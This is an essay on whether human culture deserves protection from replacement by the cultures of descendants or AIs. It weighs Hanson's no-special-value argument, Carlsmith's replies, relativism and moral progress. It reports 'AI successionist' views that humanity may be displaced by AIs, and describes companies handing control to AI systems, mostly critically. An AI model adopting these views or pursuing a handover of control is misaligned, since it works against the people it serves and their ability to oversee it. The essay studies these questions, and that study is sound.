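# Does human culture deserve protection against replacement by the cultures of descendants or AIs?

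## The question and the terms it needs

Cultures change, and parts of them disappear. Languages lose their last speakers, musical styles fall out of use, and whole societies abandon the ideas about honour or marriage that once organised them. Some people who think about advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), expect this turnover to go much further than it ever has, until the leading minds on Earth share little of what people now sing, laugh at or believe in. They disagree about whether that would be bad.

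Almost anyone would agree that losing music is bad if people are miserable without it or if something worse replaces it. The disagreement is over cases where nobody suffers and the replacement is as good or better. Some hold that nothing has gone wrong in such cases, because today's culture displaced earlier ones and has no better claim to stay than they had. Others hold that something has still gone wrong, either because a valuable thing no longer exists or because that thing was ours.

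### Terms

A *culture* is the set of socially learned practices, beliefs, values and styles that a group passes on. It includes how a family in Naples cooks, argues and mourns, but not the colour of their eyes. A *cultural feature* is one separable element of a culture, such as the sonnet. Some features are easier to separate than others. A society can drop the sonnet with little effect on the rest of its culture, but an ideal of romantic love is probably tied to its marriages, songs and law.

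*Replacement* happens when a cultural feature or a whole culture goes out of living use and a different one takes its place, whether or not the change harms anyone. The Latin alphabet replaced runes in Scandinavia even though scholars can still read them, because reading an inscription in a museum doesn't count as living use.

*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, while *instrumental value* is the value it has because of what it brings about. Someone who would regret the end of a tradition of lullabies even if babies slept just as well without it thinks the tradition has final value. A *pro tanto reason* counts in favour of something, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go, and it still counts in favour of going even when a medical emergency outweighs it.

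*Special protection* means treating the fact that a cultural feature exists, or is ours, as a reason to keep it, in addition to any good it does compared with its replacement. A town gives its old passion play special protection if it keeps the play because it already exists, even though a new festival would do everyone more good. This reason could be pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. A stronger version is hard to defend, since few people would keep every existing custom whatever the consequences.

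An argument that music has final value, meaning that it matters for its own sake, does not by itself show that the music we have deserves special protection. A person can accept the argument and still see no reason to prefer our music to an equally fine art that replaces it, because one finally valuable thing would have replaced another.

### Killing, change and continuation

Arguments about the far future often confuse three largely unrelated possibilities: people might lose their lives or property, people might live on in comfort while their culture turned into something else, or a culture might continue in beings who are not biological humans.

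The journalist Sigal Samuel reports a clear example in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be fine if humans did not survive at all, because AIs have trained on human text and so, in some sense, the human spirit will live on. Even if he is right about the spirit, that would not excuse everyone's death, just as a good biography would not excuse the murder of its subject. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that an interviewer asked the computer scientist Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and he replied that he does not think "there's anything sacred about human DNA". This is a similar mistake, because killing people is wrong whether or not their DNA is sacred.

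In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet approaching Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, more advanced than we are, and they plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. Alexander expects that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds, would side with the humans. He appeals to the basic rights of life, liberty and property, not to the value of human culture, so his verdict would stand even if the aliens had better music than ours. Killing and dispossession are therefore wrong whether or not human culture deserves protection, and anyone who wants to judge the question about culture by itself has to leave them aside.

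The line is less sharp for dispossession than for killing. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that an OpenAI employee gave at Harvard, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners give the AI systems control. If owners do the same across the economy, humans lose their leading place in commerce, and perhaps their political power, without anyone using force. It is unclear whether that counts as dispossession. Either way, the complaint is about power, and a person could make it without caring what happens to human music.

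### Four cases

Four imagined cases isolate the cultural question. In all of them people keep their lives, their property and their freedom to choose.

- Case A: the grandchildren of a small language's last speakers have every chance to learn it, prefer the language of their neighbours, and freely stop speaking it.
- Case B: a thousand years from now humans are thriving, and they have dropped all our music for arts that we could not follow.
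- Case C: humans dwindle peacefully over many generations, and AIs trained on human records go on making music and apparently caring about it.
- Case D: the AIs that come after us are enormously productive and have nothing like art.

In Case A, the ordinary case, everyone affected is human and gets what they chose, so any loss must be the loss of the language itself or of what it would have meant to somebody.

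In Case B, a whole art is at stake rather than one feature, and its replacement is stranger. Alexander imagines AI and cyborg successors whose art is beautiful in its own way but no more intelligible to us than James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. The successors in Case B are human, so a reader who dislikes the case can't be objecting to machines.

Versions of case C have circulated for decades, usually with the humans in retirement. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes robot industries paying taxes that support "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes people living on investments in an economy run by computer emulations of scanned human brains. He hopes the emulations will leave them in peace, much as working people today rarely kill retirees and take their things.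 Case C adds a gentle decline in human numbers. Alexander also allows for this, supposing that humans might die out because they came to prefer artificial partners to real relationships. The case includes the word "apparently" because an AI might compose, and behave exactly as if it loved what it composed, without feeling anything. Alexander notes that consciousness may belong to only a small subset of useful ways of processing information.

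Case D is Alexander's pessimistic story without the killing. In his version, an AI turns the galaxy into paperclips and does only the science that helps it make more. He suspects that art and music come largely from human drives to signal to one another, and that music is a by-product of how human brains work. If so, ruthless optimisation for some other goal could eliminate them.

Someone who gives present culture no special protection can still deplore case D, because nothing as good as art has replaced art. The case tests whether a person cares what the future contains, not whether they think our own culture has a claim to continue. Only A, B and C can test that, because in those cases the successor may match or surpass what it replaces. People who cite a lifeless, artless future to show that human culture needs protecting have often shown only that they want the future to contain something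 good, which their opponents mostly want too.

### How the dispute arose

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the debate's central image, intelligent machines as humanity's children, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and a culture that would pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing human biology, but he did not regard this as oblivion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted the phrase "mind children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them" and concluded that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He also complained that traditional ethics looks almost only at individuals and neglects larger beings such as cultures, which he called "super-persons". Minsky was willing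 to grant cultures moral standing but not permanence, and he warned against any that "get locked into forms that resist all further growth".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a more pessimistic view of this prospect in 2004. He worried that evolution among future minds might eliminate the activities that make life worth living, which is the fear behind case D.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research, revived Moravec's image in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette. He was answering people who predict that AI will kill everyone, and he suggested that recent advances had triggered an instinctive fear of strangers. He thinks this fear is misplaced because AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses *descendant* broadly, for any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to, whether through DNA or learning.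 He counts as "genes" whatever codes for behaviour, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Laughter, friendship, art, music, law and liberty are among the genes he says people are now building into AIs. Another post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, extends the term to novels and to the authors those novels influence.

Hanson went on to argue that culture has already changed so much that its present form has no special value. In a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace that appears in Lantz, *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he tried to get her to agree that human values could change by any amount over time, then suggested that most fear of AI may be fear of future change in general. This moved the argument from killing, where his 2023 essay had started, to culture.

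The argument reached a general audience in 2026, mostly under the name of *AI successionism*, the view that AIs may or should take humanity's place as the leading form of mind. Samuel's Vox article described an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", held in New York in September 2025 and attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She attributes two stronger claims to successionists, that it is wrong even to align AIs with human values and that we should hand over the world even if we go extinct. A person could accept that AIs may one day take the lead without accepting either claim.

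Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that may not include humans* that Dan Faggella, the symposium's organiser, who runs an AI market research firm, defines a worthy successor as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a consequence, moral value. This definition does not mention art, and the AIs of case D might well meet it. At the symposium, though, Faggella described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries and that a successor might carry further, which requires more than productivity.

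Émile P. Torres (2026), a critic of the movement, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a second group. This group would also like our biological species to be replaced, but by posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, with enhanced bodies or with minds uploaded to computers. Successionists in the narrow sense want AIs built from scratch, which would displace us "like an invasive species". The second group does exist. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called us "the first species ever to design our own descendants" and hoped for a successful merge with machines. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his dinner guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to reproduce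 biologically.

Torres is right that the distinction matters, although Samuel had not missed it, since she reports both transhumanists and posthumanists among the symposium's guests. It matters less for the question about culture, because an uploaded human could drop music as easily as an AI could. Torres also makes a more doubtful claim, that it is "totally implausible" that posthumans and ordinary humans will live side by side, as some people hope, arguing that posthumans would have no reason to keep a species that was useless and in the way. If this forecast is correct, case C will rarely come about as gently as described, but that would not settle whether the loss of a culture is bad in itself.

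The dispute has since reached AI companies. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

### The main positions

Hanson defends the *no-special-value claim*, that present human culture has no greater value or right to persist than earlier or later cultures. Successionists such as Faggella go further and hold that a sufficiently superior AI would have a better claim to the future than we do. Alexander judges a successor largely by what it contains, and would accept one that was conscious, made up of distinct individuals and interested in art and philosophy, provided it did not take over by force. *Existing-value conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist even when more valuable things could replace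 them, conflicts with all three positions. Defenders of *partiality* give extra weight to their own family, culture or species, as Samuel does when she writes that "we're valuable to us". Others judge a change by how it comes about. They object to *value drift*, a change in what a population cares about that nobody chose through reflection, but accept even a drastic change if people would approve of it after learning the relevant facts and arguments.

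## The claim that present human culture has no special value

Hanson makes his case for the no-special-value claim in pieces, across blog posts and recorded conversations. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Human cultures are highly plastic, so people can grow up to hold very different values.
2. Values changed enormously in the past, mostly through competition and circumstance, with argument playing a small part.
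3. They will go on changing, and faster, with or without AI.
4. We do not think our ancestors should have stopped the changes that led to us.
5. Nothing marks out the present as the place for change to stop.
6. Present human culture therefore has no better claim to persist than our ancestors' cultures had.

Hanson takes the point about plasticity from anthropology. In a conversation with Grace that Lantz paraphrases, he said the field's main lesson is how varied human values can be. He explains past change by competition. Practices that help a group survive, grow or attract imitators spread until the environment changes and favours others. Farming, for instance, rewarded hierarchy and obedience. Over the past few centuries wealth has eased the pressures that made farmers conform, and he thinks people have partly returned to the ways of foragers. They still accept hierarchy at work, but outside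 work they favour travel, art, democracy and looser sexual rules.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post summarizing what he learned from those conversations, Hanson writes that reason has had "only a modest influence" on past changes in human values, and he expects that to continue. He also expects values to change faster. He told Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled about every 250,000 years, a few centuries ago it doubled every thousand years, and now it doubles about every fifteen years. If values keep pace with the economy, a few more accelerations of that size could leave our descendants' values further from ours than ours are from the pharaohs'.

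In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson blames some of the hostility to AI on prejudice against metal minds. But nothing in his account of change depends on AI, so he suggested to Grace that most of the fear is really fear of the future. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he uses this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they argue that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that minds that feel joy or contain anything of value are so rare that an AI is unlikely to be one. He replies that this proves "way too much", because it applies to any descendants whom training or selection has changed, including human ones.

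Hanson is fair to ask for consistency. Someone who fears changes in AI values but accepts changes in human values should explain the difference. But a reader could become consistent either by no longer worrying about AIs or by starting to worry about their great-grandchildren. The point may also apply to less of the AI debate than Hanson supposes. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a blog post that takes up his question of which values to pass on, guesses that differences over values explain maybe 10% of the disagreement about AI safety.

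### What the conclusion could mean

"No better claim" could mean at least three things: that all cultures are equally valuable (*equal value*), that nobody is entitled to favour their own culture (*impartiality*), or that our judgement of later cultures carries no weight (*no authority*). People can hold any one of these views without the others. A judge at a singing contest who refuses to vote for her own son is being impartial, but she doesn't think that all the singers are equally good. Similarly, a man who admits that he can't tell good Noh theatre from bad claims no authority on the subject, but still thinks that some Noh is better than the rest.

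Plasticity and past change alone support none of the three. Medical beliefs have varied about as much as values have, but that doesn't make leeches as good as antibiotics. Inferring equal value from variety requires assuming either that values can't be right or wrong or that every culture gets them equally right, and anthropology establishes neither.

If our values came to us through competition and accident rather than argument, it is hard to see why anyone should use them to judge other people's values. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson says that much of what fills our minds got there "without careful consideration", so we should wonder about all of it. He also gives a more technical reason. Economists infer what people value from what they choose, and this method gives precise answers only about options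 close to the ones people have actually faced. Nobody has had to choose between hip hop and an art that does not exist yet, so our values may not extend that far. Hanson adds that he can find no principle for deciding whether we care about the song, the genre or music in general.

But if the careless origins of our values are a reason to distrust our judgment that the future's music is worse, they are also a reason to distrust a judgment that it is just as good. The same doubt applies to our successors' opinion of us, unless their values have better origins, and Hanson expects that they won't. Someone with no authority to judge should be undecided, and people who can't tell whether a loss matters usually have reason to be careful.

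The premise about ancestors supports impartiality between generations. If the ancient Greeks had no right to stop us, and our position is no different from theirs, then we have no right to stop whoever comes next. This is the most persuasive part of Hanson's argument, but our claim would be no better than the Greeks' whether both generations had one or neither did. Almost nothing survives of ancient Greek music. A Greek who loved it may have had a good reason to want it kept, which other reasons outweighed or nobody acted on, and we can regret the loss without wishing we had never existed. Special protection requires only a pro tanto reason of this sort, and every generation could have one for its own culture. The argument therefore rules out privileging the present, but not this modest form of special protection.

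Hanson relies more on the arguments that we should be impartial and that we have no authority over our descendants than on the claim that all cultures are equally valuable. Grace asked him whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what matters to us. In Lantz's paraphrase, he answered that this seemed neither feasible nor fair, and asked why they should not choose what they become, as we do. When Mowshowitz pressed him about an AI that makes only paperclips, he said that he finds such value judgements very hard. Yet he also said that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him, which implies that he does not think all possible successors are equally valuable.

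### How far values have changed

Grace doubted that human values have changed as much as Hanson thinks. She argued that instrumental values change a lot, but the core values underneath them, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. For example, she enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy other foods instead, but she would not want to stop valuing eating food she likes. On this view, many of the differences between us and the Greeks may be in instrumental values.

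Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people don't know which of their values are the core ones. He said they can't tell, for example, whether they want profit in order to be liked or the reverse. Grace agreed that people don't know their core values, though this weakens both of their positions, because Hanson can't show that those values have changed if nobody can identify them.

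Even if Grace is right, her distinction does little to protect culture. A more abstract core value is easier to find in every society, but preserving it protects fewer specific practices. "Food one likes", for example, would survive even if every present cuisine disappeared. A constant human core can reassure someone who worries that the future will be joyless, but not someone who worries about losing a particular tradition such as flamenco.

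Hanson expects more of human culture to last than his premises suggest. He told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that laughter, anger, love, law, markets and language exist for functional reasons, so we should expect some version of each to last. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, though, he denies that any "unmodifiable 'human core'" will do much to limit change. The two statements are consistent if features such as love and law last only while they are useful. A feature that arose as a by-product and has no function, which he calls a spandrel, would then have no such reason to last. If Alexander is right that music is a by-product of how human brains work, music belongs in that group.

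Mowshowitz accepted that values had changed, but he thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and find much to like in our world. Hanson suggested setting aside gains in power, such as longer lives and better houses, and then listed what ancient people would deplore in our values. We no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages, and we talk back to elders and authority. We indulge ourselves, put romance before devotion to family, and sleep around. Many of them would also dislike how thoroughly we command and destroy nature.

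Mowshowitz replied that most of the old attitudes had kept a society prosperous and orderly, and that people would drop them once they saw that the need had passed. Much ancient worship was a transaction, and someone who prayed to Apollo for practical benefits would be fine with stopping if there were none. This is plausible for Apollo but much less so for family honour. Hanson's answer was that whatever function these attitudes served, the people who held them did not think of them as functional. A son who honours his father because he believes fathers deserve it will not stop when he learns that the harvest no longer depends on it.

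Mowshowitz also said that if someone offered him a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, he would not be very happy, because those are not his values, but he would be mostly fine with it. He thought the same of most past civilisations. He accepts these cultures without ranking them equal to his own. He thinks nearly all human cultures are good enough, and he credits this to the way biological humans work. The example is weak evidence, because the earliest known Chinese writing is more than seven centuries younger than 2000 BC, so nobody knows in any detail what people there valued. Mowshowitz was expressing confidence in human beings, so his remark supports the no-special-value claim only if the successors are also human.

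### What changed them, and whether that matters

How much reasoning has contributed to moral change is debatable. Hanson thinks people mostly go along with their world as it changes around them. Ethics professors writing for the Prindle Institute hold that moral reasoning "truly fuels moral progress", provided it comes from mutual trust and respect, though they concede that people regularly use reasoning to defend values they already have. Jeremy Bentham's example fits Hanson's view better. In the 1780s Bentham wrote a careful argument against punishing sex between men, but he never published it, and England kept laws against such sex until 1967. The argument existed for nearly two centuries before the law changed, so the change must have required more than the argument.

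But the cause of a change does not determine whether it was good. Suppose slavery declined in some country only because machines made it unprofitable. Its former defenders might still have agreed, after hearing the case against it, that the country was better off. Such *endorsement on reflection* is possible even if facts and arguments did not cause the change. Hanson's premise is about causes, so it cannot by itself show that our ancestors would have rejected what we became.

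### Whether our gladness proves anything

Hanson told Aaronson that if people in the past could have seen where things were going and voted on it, they might have voted no. We are here because they didn't see it coming and didn't coordinate to prevent it, and presumably we are glad of that.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He starts by supposing that Hanson is right about the facts, and that even without AI, human values would drift until future people were like paperclip-makers to us and built a world that was worthless from our point of view. Carlsmith says this would give anyone who cares whether the future has value a reason to exert more control over it.

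He does not think such control has to fix today's opinions for ever, since it can leave room for whatever changes we would endorse on reflection. Nor does it have to involve brainwashing, a word that Hanson has used for it. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because there was never a Sally to brainwash. (The example fits people who do not exist yet. It fits less well with retraining an AI that already does, and Carlsmith notes that current training methods raise a more serious worry of this kind.)

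He then argues that our being glad the Greeks let us happen does not show that they did well. Almost everyone who comes into being with some set of values is glad that the process did not produce someone with different values instead. If we mistakenly set in motion a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not controlled the future's values more tightly, but that would not show that we had done well.

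Carlsmith proposes a better test, which is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. If we could bring him to see that this is false, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. If most Greeks would come to accept most of our values in this way, their example does support letting future values develop without our control.

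Hanson can't easily accept this account, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. As Carlsmith reads him, he wants to say both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should use their example to decide how much to control the future. Following that advice means accepting a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith asks why that would be good, and the six steps don't include an answer.

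Hanson has other arguments against preventing cultural change. He told Grace that he would prefer a weird civilisation that spreads across the galaxies to a familiar one that polices its descendants and slowly decays in one solar system. He told Mowshowitz that managing how values evolve would require some form of global government, which people have little experience of running and which would be enormously dangerous. In *AI is Acceleration* he adds that ancestors who wanted to prevent such changes would need unprecedented powers over their descendants. These are serious arguments about the drawbacks of stopping change, but they would apply even if present culture were the best there could ever be, so they don't support the claim that it has no special value.

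The Greek test also has weaknesses. Aaronson suggested that Plato, after a decade in the present, would come to find it ordinary. Perhaps he would, but people can get used to things they never approve of. The decade might also change Plato through the same impersonal pressures that Hanson describes, and then his approval would be another product of drift. A fair test has to give him facts and arguments without wearing him down, and it is not obvious that anyone could clearly separate the two.

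The test also works better for morals than for the rest of culture. Aristotle's view of slavery rested on refutable claims, but no comparable argument applies to a Greek who prefers lyre music to ours. He might learn everything about our music and still prefer his own without being mistaken. Reflection may therefore not settle Case B either way. Carlsmith considers the matter open. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, and he admits to a discomfort about controlling future people's values that his own argument does not remove.

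### Relativism about epochs

Others conclude that present human culture has no special value from relativism, the view that no neutral standpoint exists from which to rank cultures. They can cite the historian Leopold von Ranke, who told King Maximilian II of Bavaria in lectures in 1854 that every epoch is immediate to God. Ranke was attacking the idea that earlier generations matter only as steps towards later ones. He said that an epoch's worth lies in its own existence, not in what comes out of it.

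Ranke was not quite a relativist, since he believed that God regards all epochs equally. Without God, his saying leaves epochs unranked but doesn't guarantee that they are equal. And if an epoch's worth lies in its own existence, that worth doesn't depend on what comes later, just as the worth of the madrigal doesn't depend on the opera that followed it. A splendid successor then can't make up for the loss of what came before, so someone who wants to protect present culture could quote Ranke as readily as Hanson could.

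Bernard Williams gave a more careful version in "The Truth in Relativism" (1975). He called an outlook a *real option* for a group if its members could adopt it and live by it without losing their grip on reality, and could make sense of the change by comparing the two outlooks, so far as comparison is possible. Otherwise the confrontation is only *notional*, meaning that they can know about the outlook but can't adopt it. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now, because a person who tried to live it would be playing a part. Williams thought that words such as "true" and "right" keep their ordinary force when an outlook is a real option, but lose their point in a purely notional confrontation, because the question of which outlook to adopt does not arise.

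The music of Case B, a thousand years away and closed to us, looks notional in this sense, so Williams supports the no-authority reading better than Hanson's remarks about sloppy origins do. But unlike the age of the samurai, the far future depends partly on what people do now, so our verdict on it matters even if we could never live there. The change would also be gradual. Each generation meets the next one's ways as a real option, which it can argue about, adopt or refuse. Aaronson told Hanson that people accept a change of one per cent per generation even when it eventually adds up to a very different world. If so, appraisal has a point at every step, although it might have none between our culture and the far future's.

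Indifference does not follow from relativism in any case. If there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank cultures, there is none from which to rank them as equal, and "treat all cultures alike" is one more value that some cultures hold and others reject. Williams made this complaint in *Morality* (1972) about what he called vulgar relativism, which holds that "right" can only mean right for a particular society, but concludes that interfering with other societies is wrong for everyone. A relativist who loves fado has as much reason to want it to last as anyone else who loves it. Grace made the same point to Hanson without any theory when she said that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value.

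Even if present human culture and its replacement had equal value, that would not justify the replacement, because a swap between equals gains nothing. A library has no reason to burn a novel and commission another just as good. Replacement also has drawbacks, since people have to learn new ways and old skills go to waste. It would therefore need some other justification, such as the grandchildren's free choice in Case A. Equal value would also contradict the case made by successionists such as Faggella, which depends on the new culture being superior.

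The claim that cultures have equal value also applies only to things that have some value to begin with. A reader's comment on *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* explains this well. Hanson assumes that AIs will have values of their own, and sees no reason to prefer ours, just as we do not think our distant ancestors' values much better than ours. Many of his opponents suspect that AIs will have no values at all, only a thoughtless drive to optimise something. The commenter asks whether automated factories turning out self-driving cars, with no humans left, would be a good future with different values or simply a loss. This example is close to Case D, and someone can believe that all human cultures are equal without counting the factories as a culture.

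### Moral progress

Most people who compare Aristotle's Athens with the present don't think the two are morally equal. Lantz asks readers to imagine a time machine that will drop them either at a random date in history or a hundred years after it, and expects them to choose the later date. Medicine and plumbing may explain much of that preference, but the decline of slavery presumably explains some of it too.

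If there has been moral progress, cultures are not equal in value, and premise 4 can be explained without assuming that they are. The changes were good, so our ancestors should not have stopped them. This does not support keeping present culture as it is. If progress continues, our descendants will see mistakes in our ideals that we can't see, and an ideal protected today may be one of those mistakes. Progress can also consist in losing part of a culture, such as a pointless taboo. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, count emancipation from surplus moral constraints as an important type of moral progress.

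It is hard to establish whether there has been moral progress. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, points out that anyone who accepts the moral views of their own time, whether in Sparta or today, will find those views closer to the truth than earlier ones. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each running from -1 to +1. On his Random Walk Theory, values change over time without tending towards any particular settings, and people endorse whatever values they happen to have. On the Arc of History Theory, values tend over long periods towards the correct settings. If +0.8 is correct on some scale, cultures near it should stay near it, and cultures that start at -0.6 should move slowly towards it, with setbacks. A survey of many cultures over centuries could be used to test whether some values tend to persist once a culture reaches them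 and whether values trend in one direction. Schwitzgebel has outlined this test but not carried it out.

Even a clear result from the survey would not refute Hanson's position, because he does not believe that values follow a random walk. Competition also produces trends and makes some values hard to abandon. If democracies grew rich and their neighbours copied them, democratic values would spread and persist whether or not they were correct. We could learn from the survey whether values have changed in a consistent direction, but not whether they spread because they were correct or because the societies that held them succeeded.

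If looser and freer values came with wealth, as Hanson's story about farmers and foragers implies, they could disappear if people became poor again. In *AI is Acceleration*, he expects wages to eventually fall back to subsistence level and large firms to constrain love, friendship and parenting more tightly. Much of what people now call moral progress might then turn out to have depended on temporary wealth. In that case, someone who thinks those values are correct has a reason to protect them that doesn't depend on their being ours.

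That post also conflicts with premise 5. Hanson writes that most human culture was quite adaptive until a few centuries ago, but that life outside work has since been "drifting into maladaption" because cultures have become less varied, face weaker selection, and change faster. If so, present culture does differ from earlier culture, but for the worse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that his culture's songs, stories and festivals bring tears to his eyes, but that he now sees that culture as broken. However, "adaptive" describes how well a practice sustains and spreads itself, not how valuable it is, so an advertising jingle can be more adaptive than a requiem.

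Progress in one part of a culture doesn't have to extend to the rest. People who are certain that the abolition of slavery was an improvement rarely think that Ravel was an improvement on Bach. A change in how much a culture values liberty may be for better or worse, while a change in its songs, jokes or language is neither. Cultures could then be unequal in their morals but roughly equal in their arts, and future moral improvements would be no evidence for or against keeping our music.

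## How much a cultural feature can change before it is lost

Whether music has disappeared in Case B depends on what "music" means. Someone who means patterned sound that human ears enjoy will say it has gone, while someone who means any demanding art that people make and love may say it has only changed. The two can agree about everything people do a thousand years from now and still disagree about whether those people have lost anything. So anyone who claims a loss has to describe what is missing precisely enough to show whether its successor counts as the same thing.

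### Hanson's ladder

Hanson raised this problem in a conversation with Grace, which Lantz paraphrases. Someone who likes a particular song might accept losing it as long as people still like hip hop. They might then accept losing hip hop as long as people still like music. Finally, they might accept losing music too, as long as people enjoy something like it that is complex, difficult and impressive and leaves room for skill and expression. Hanson asked where a person should stop, and said it bothered him that there is no principle for choosing.

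Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. This doesn't help a woman who can't tell whether she loves hip hop or only music in general. But it does explain why she needs no further principle, since people can be fond of a song without one.

She may also value several rungs at once. If the song disappears and hip hop stays, she has lost one thing she valued and kept others. She could settle for that and still miss the song. Hanson overlooks this when he asks where to stop, because he assumes that people who would settle for a higher rung don't care about the lower ones.

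A rough way to find out what people value is to ask what they would accept instead. Someone who would happily swap broccoli for another food they liked probably doesn't care much about broccoli itself. A couple who refuse to swap their wedding song for a better one value that song itself. The test gets less reliable as the substitutes get stranger, because nobody knows how they would feel about an art form that doesn't exist yet.

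A cultural feature can also belong to more than one broader category. Hip hop is music, verse, and a tradition that young people in the Bronx started in the 1970s. If people in the future recite intricate rhymes without a beat, hip hop will have survived as verse but not as music. Judging its survival by whether music survives therefore assumes that the music is what mattered about it.

In Case B, the song, hip hop and music are all lost, but something like music survives if the new arts are difficult, expressive and enjoyed. They count even though we couldn't follow them, because this broadest category doesn't require an art to please us. Anyone who says that nothing of value has been lost would have to claim that nobody valued music as music, which is hard to believe of most musicians.

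Case C is different because every rung of Hanson's ladder involves people liking something, and the AIs may not enjoy music or count as people. If they enjoy nothing, no rung would survive even if the exact song played every night. If they do enjoy it, and we count them as people, every rung could survive. Case C could then preserve more of our music than Case B does, including songs that the humans of Case B dropped. Describing the music more generally doesn't settle whether the AIs enjoy it or count as people.

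In Case D, the AIs have nothing like art, so all of Hanson's rungs fail, but he has hinted at a higher one. He told Mowshowitz that if AIs made something with "a lot of complex parts interacting", it would look interesting to him. Enormously productive AIs could easily make such a thing without having art. A description can be so general that almost any future fits it, so saying that "some version" of a feature will survive means little unless the speaker specifies the version.

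Hanson reassures people that some version of laughter and love will last because they serve functions. He told Aaronson that people reply that they want the human versions, and say future beings need to "love and laugh our way". But if laughter lasts only because it helps groups bond, anything that bonded them equally well could replace it.

### What keeps a culture the same

A culture can survive the loss of most of its features. An English household today shares little with one in 1500, including its religion and food, but most people would call both English. Political philosophers have tried to explain how a culture survives such change, because a government can't protect a minority culture without knowing what would count as its survival.

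Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights on liberal grounds, distinguishes a culture's existence from its character. Its character is the values, practices and institutions its members have at a given time, and these can change dramatically while the culture goes on existing. His example, discussed in *Rethinking Culture* (Patten 2011), is Quebec's Quiet Revolution, when French-speaking Quebecers took most of their schools and hospitals out of the Catholic Church's control and many stopped going to Mass. Kymlicka thinks it right for members' choices to change their culture's character, but he objects when outsiders' choices threaten its survival.

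Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, objects that Kymlicka never explains how to identify a culture other than by its character. Kymlicka's remarks about choice suggest that a culture continues when its members choose the changes and ends when outsiders impose them. Patten rejects this test, citing the story of a man called Misael, which he takes from the ecologist John Terborgh.

Misael, a legendary archer, belonged to the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon. He moved his family to the river port of Boca Manu because the school there was better, although his skills were in little demand there and he had to take menial work. His children will grow up mostly among Spanish speakers who are not Machiguenga. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will end through its members' own choices.

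Terborgh thought the loss consisted of skills and ways of thinking that the children would never acquire. His critics replied that Machiguenga culture had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies. Patten agrees with Terborgh that the culture is disappearing, but thinks this is because its members no longer pass it on.

Patten argues that people share a culture to the extent that the same *formative conditions* have shaped them and these conditions are distinct from those that shape others. Formative conditions include family, school, work, government, media and language. A culture continues as long as its existing members control the upbringing of newcomers, and its transmission breaks if they lose or surrender that control. They control a school, for example, if they hold most of the important posts or if many of the pupils come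 from their families. The definition does not depend on any particular belief or practice. Quebec's culture continued because French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that transformed it, and that generation brought up the next.

Patten compares cultures to species, which many biologists define by descent rather than by a list of traits. He also distinguishes continuity from identity. The French culture of 1600 continued in both France and French Canada, but by 1800 the two places had different cultures. Human culture could branch in the same way if people settled other planets.

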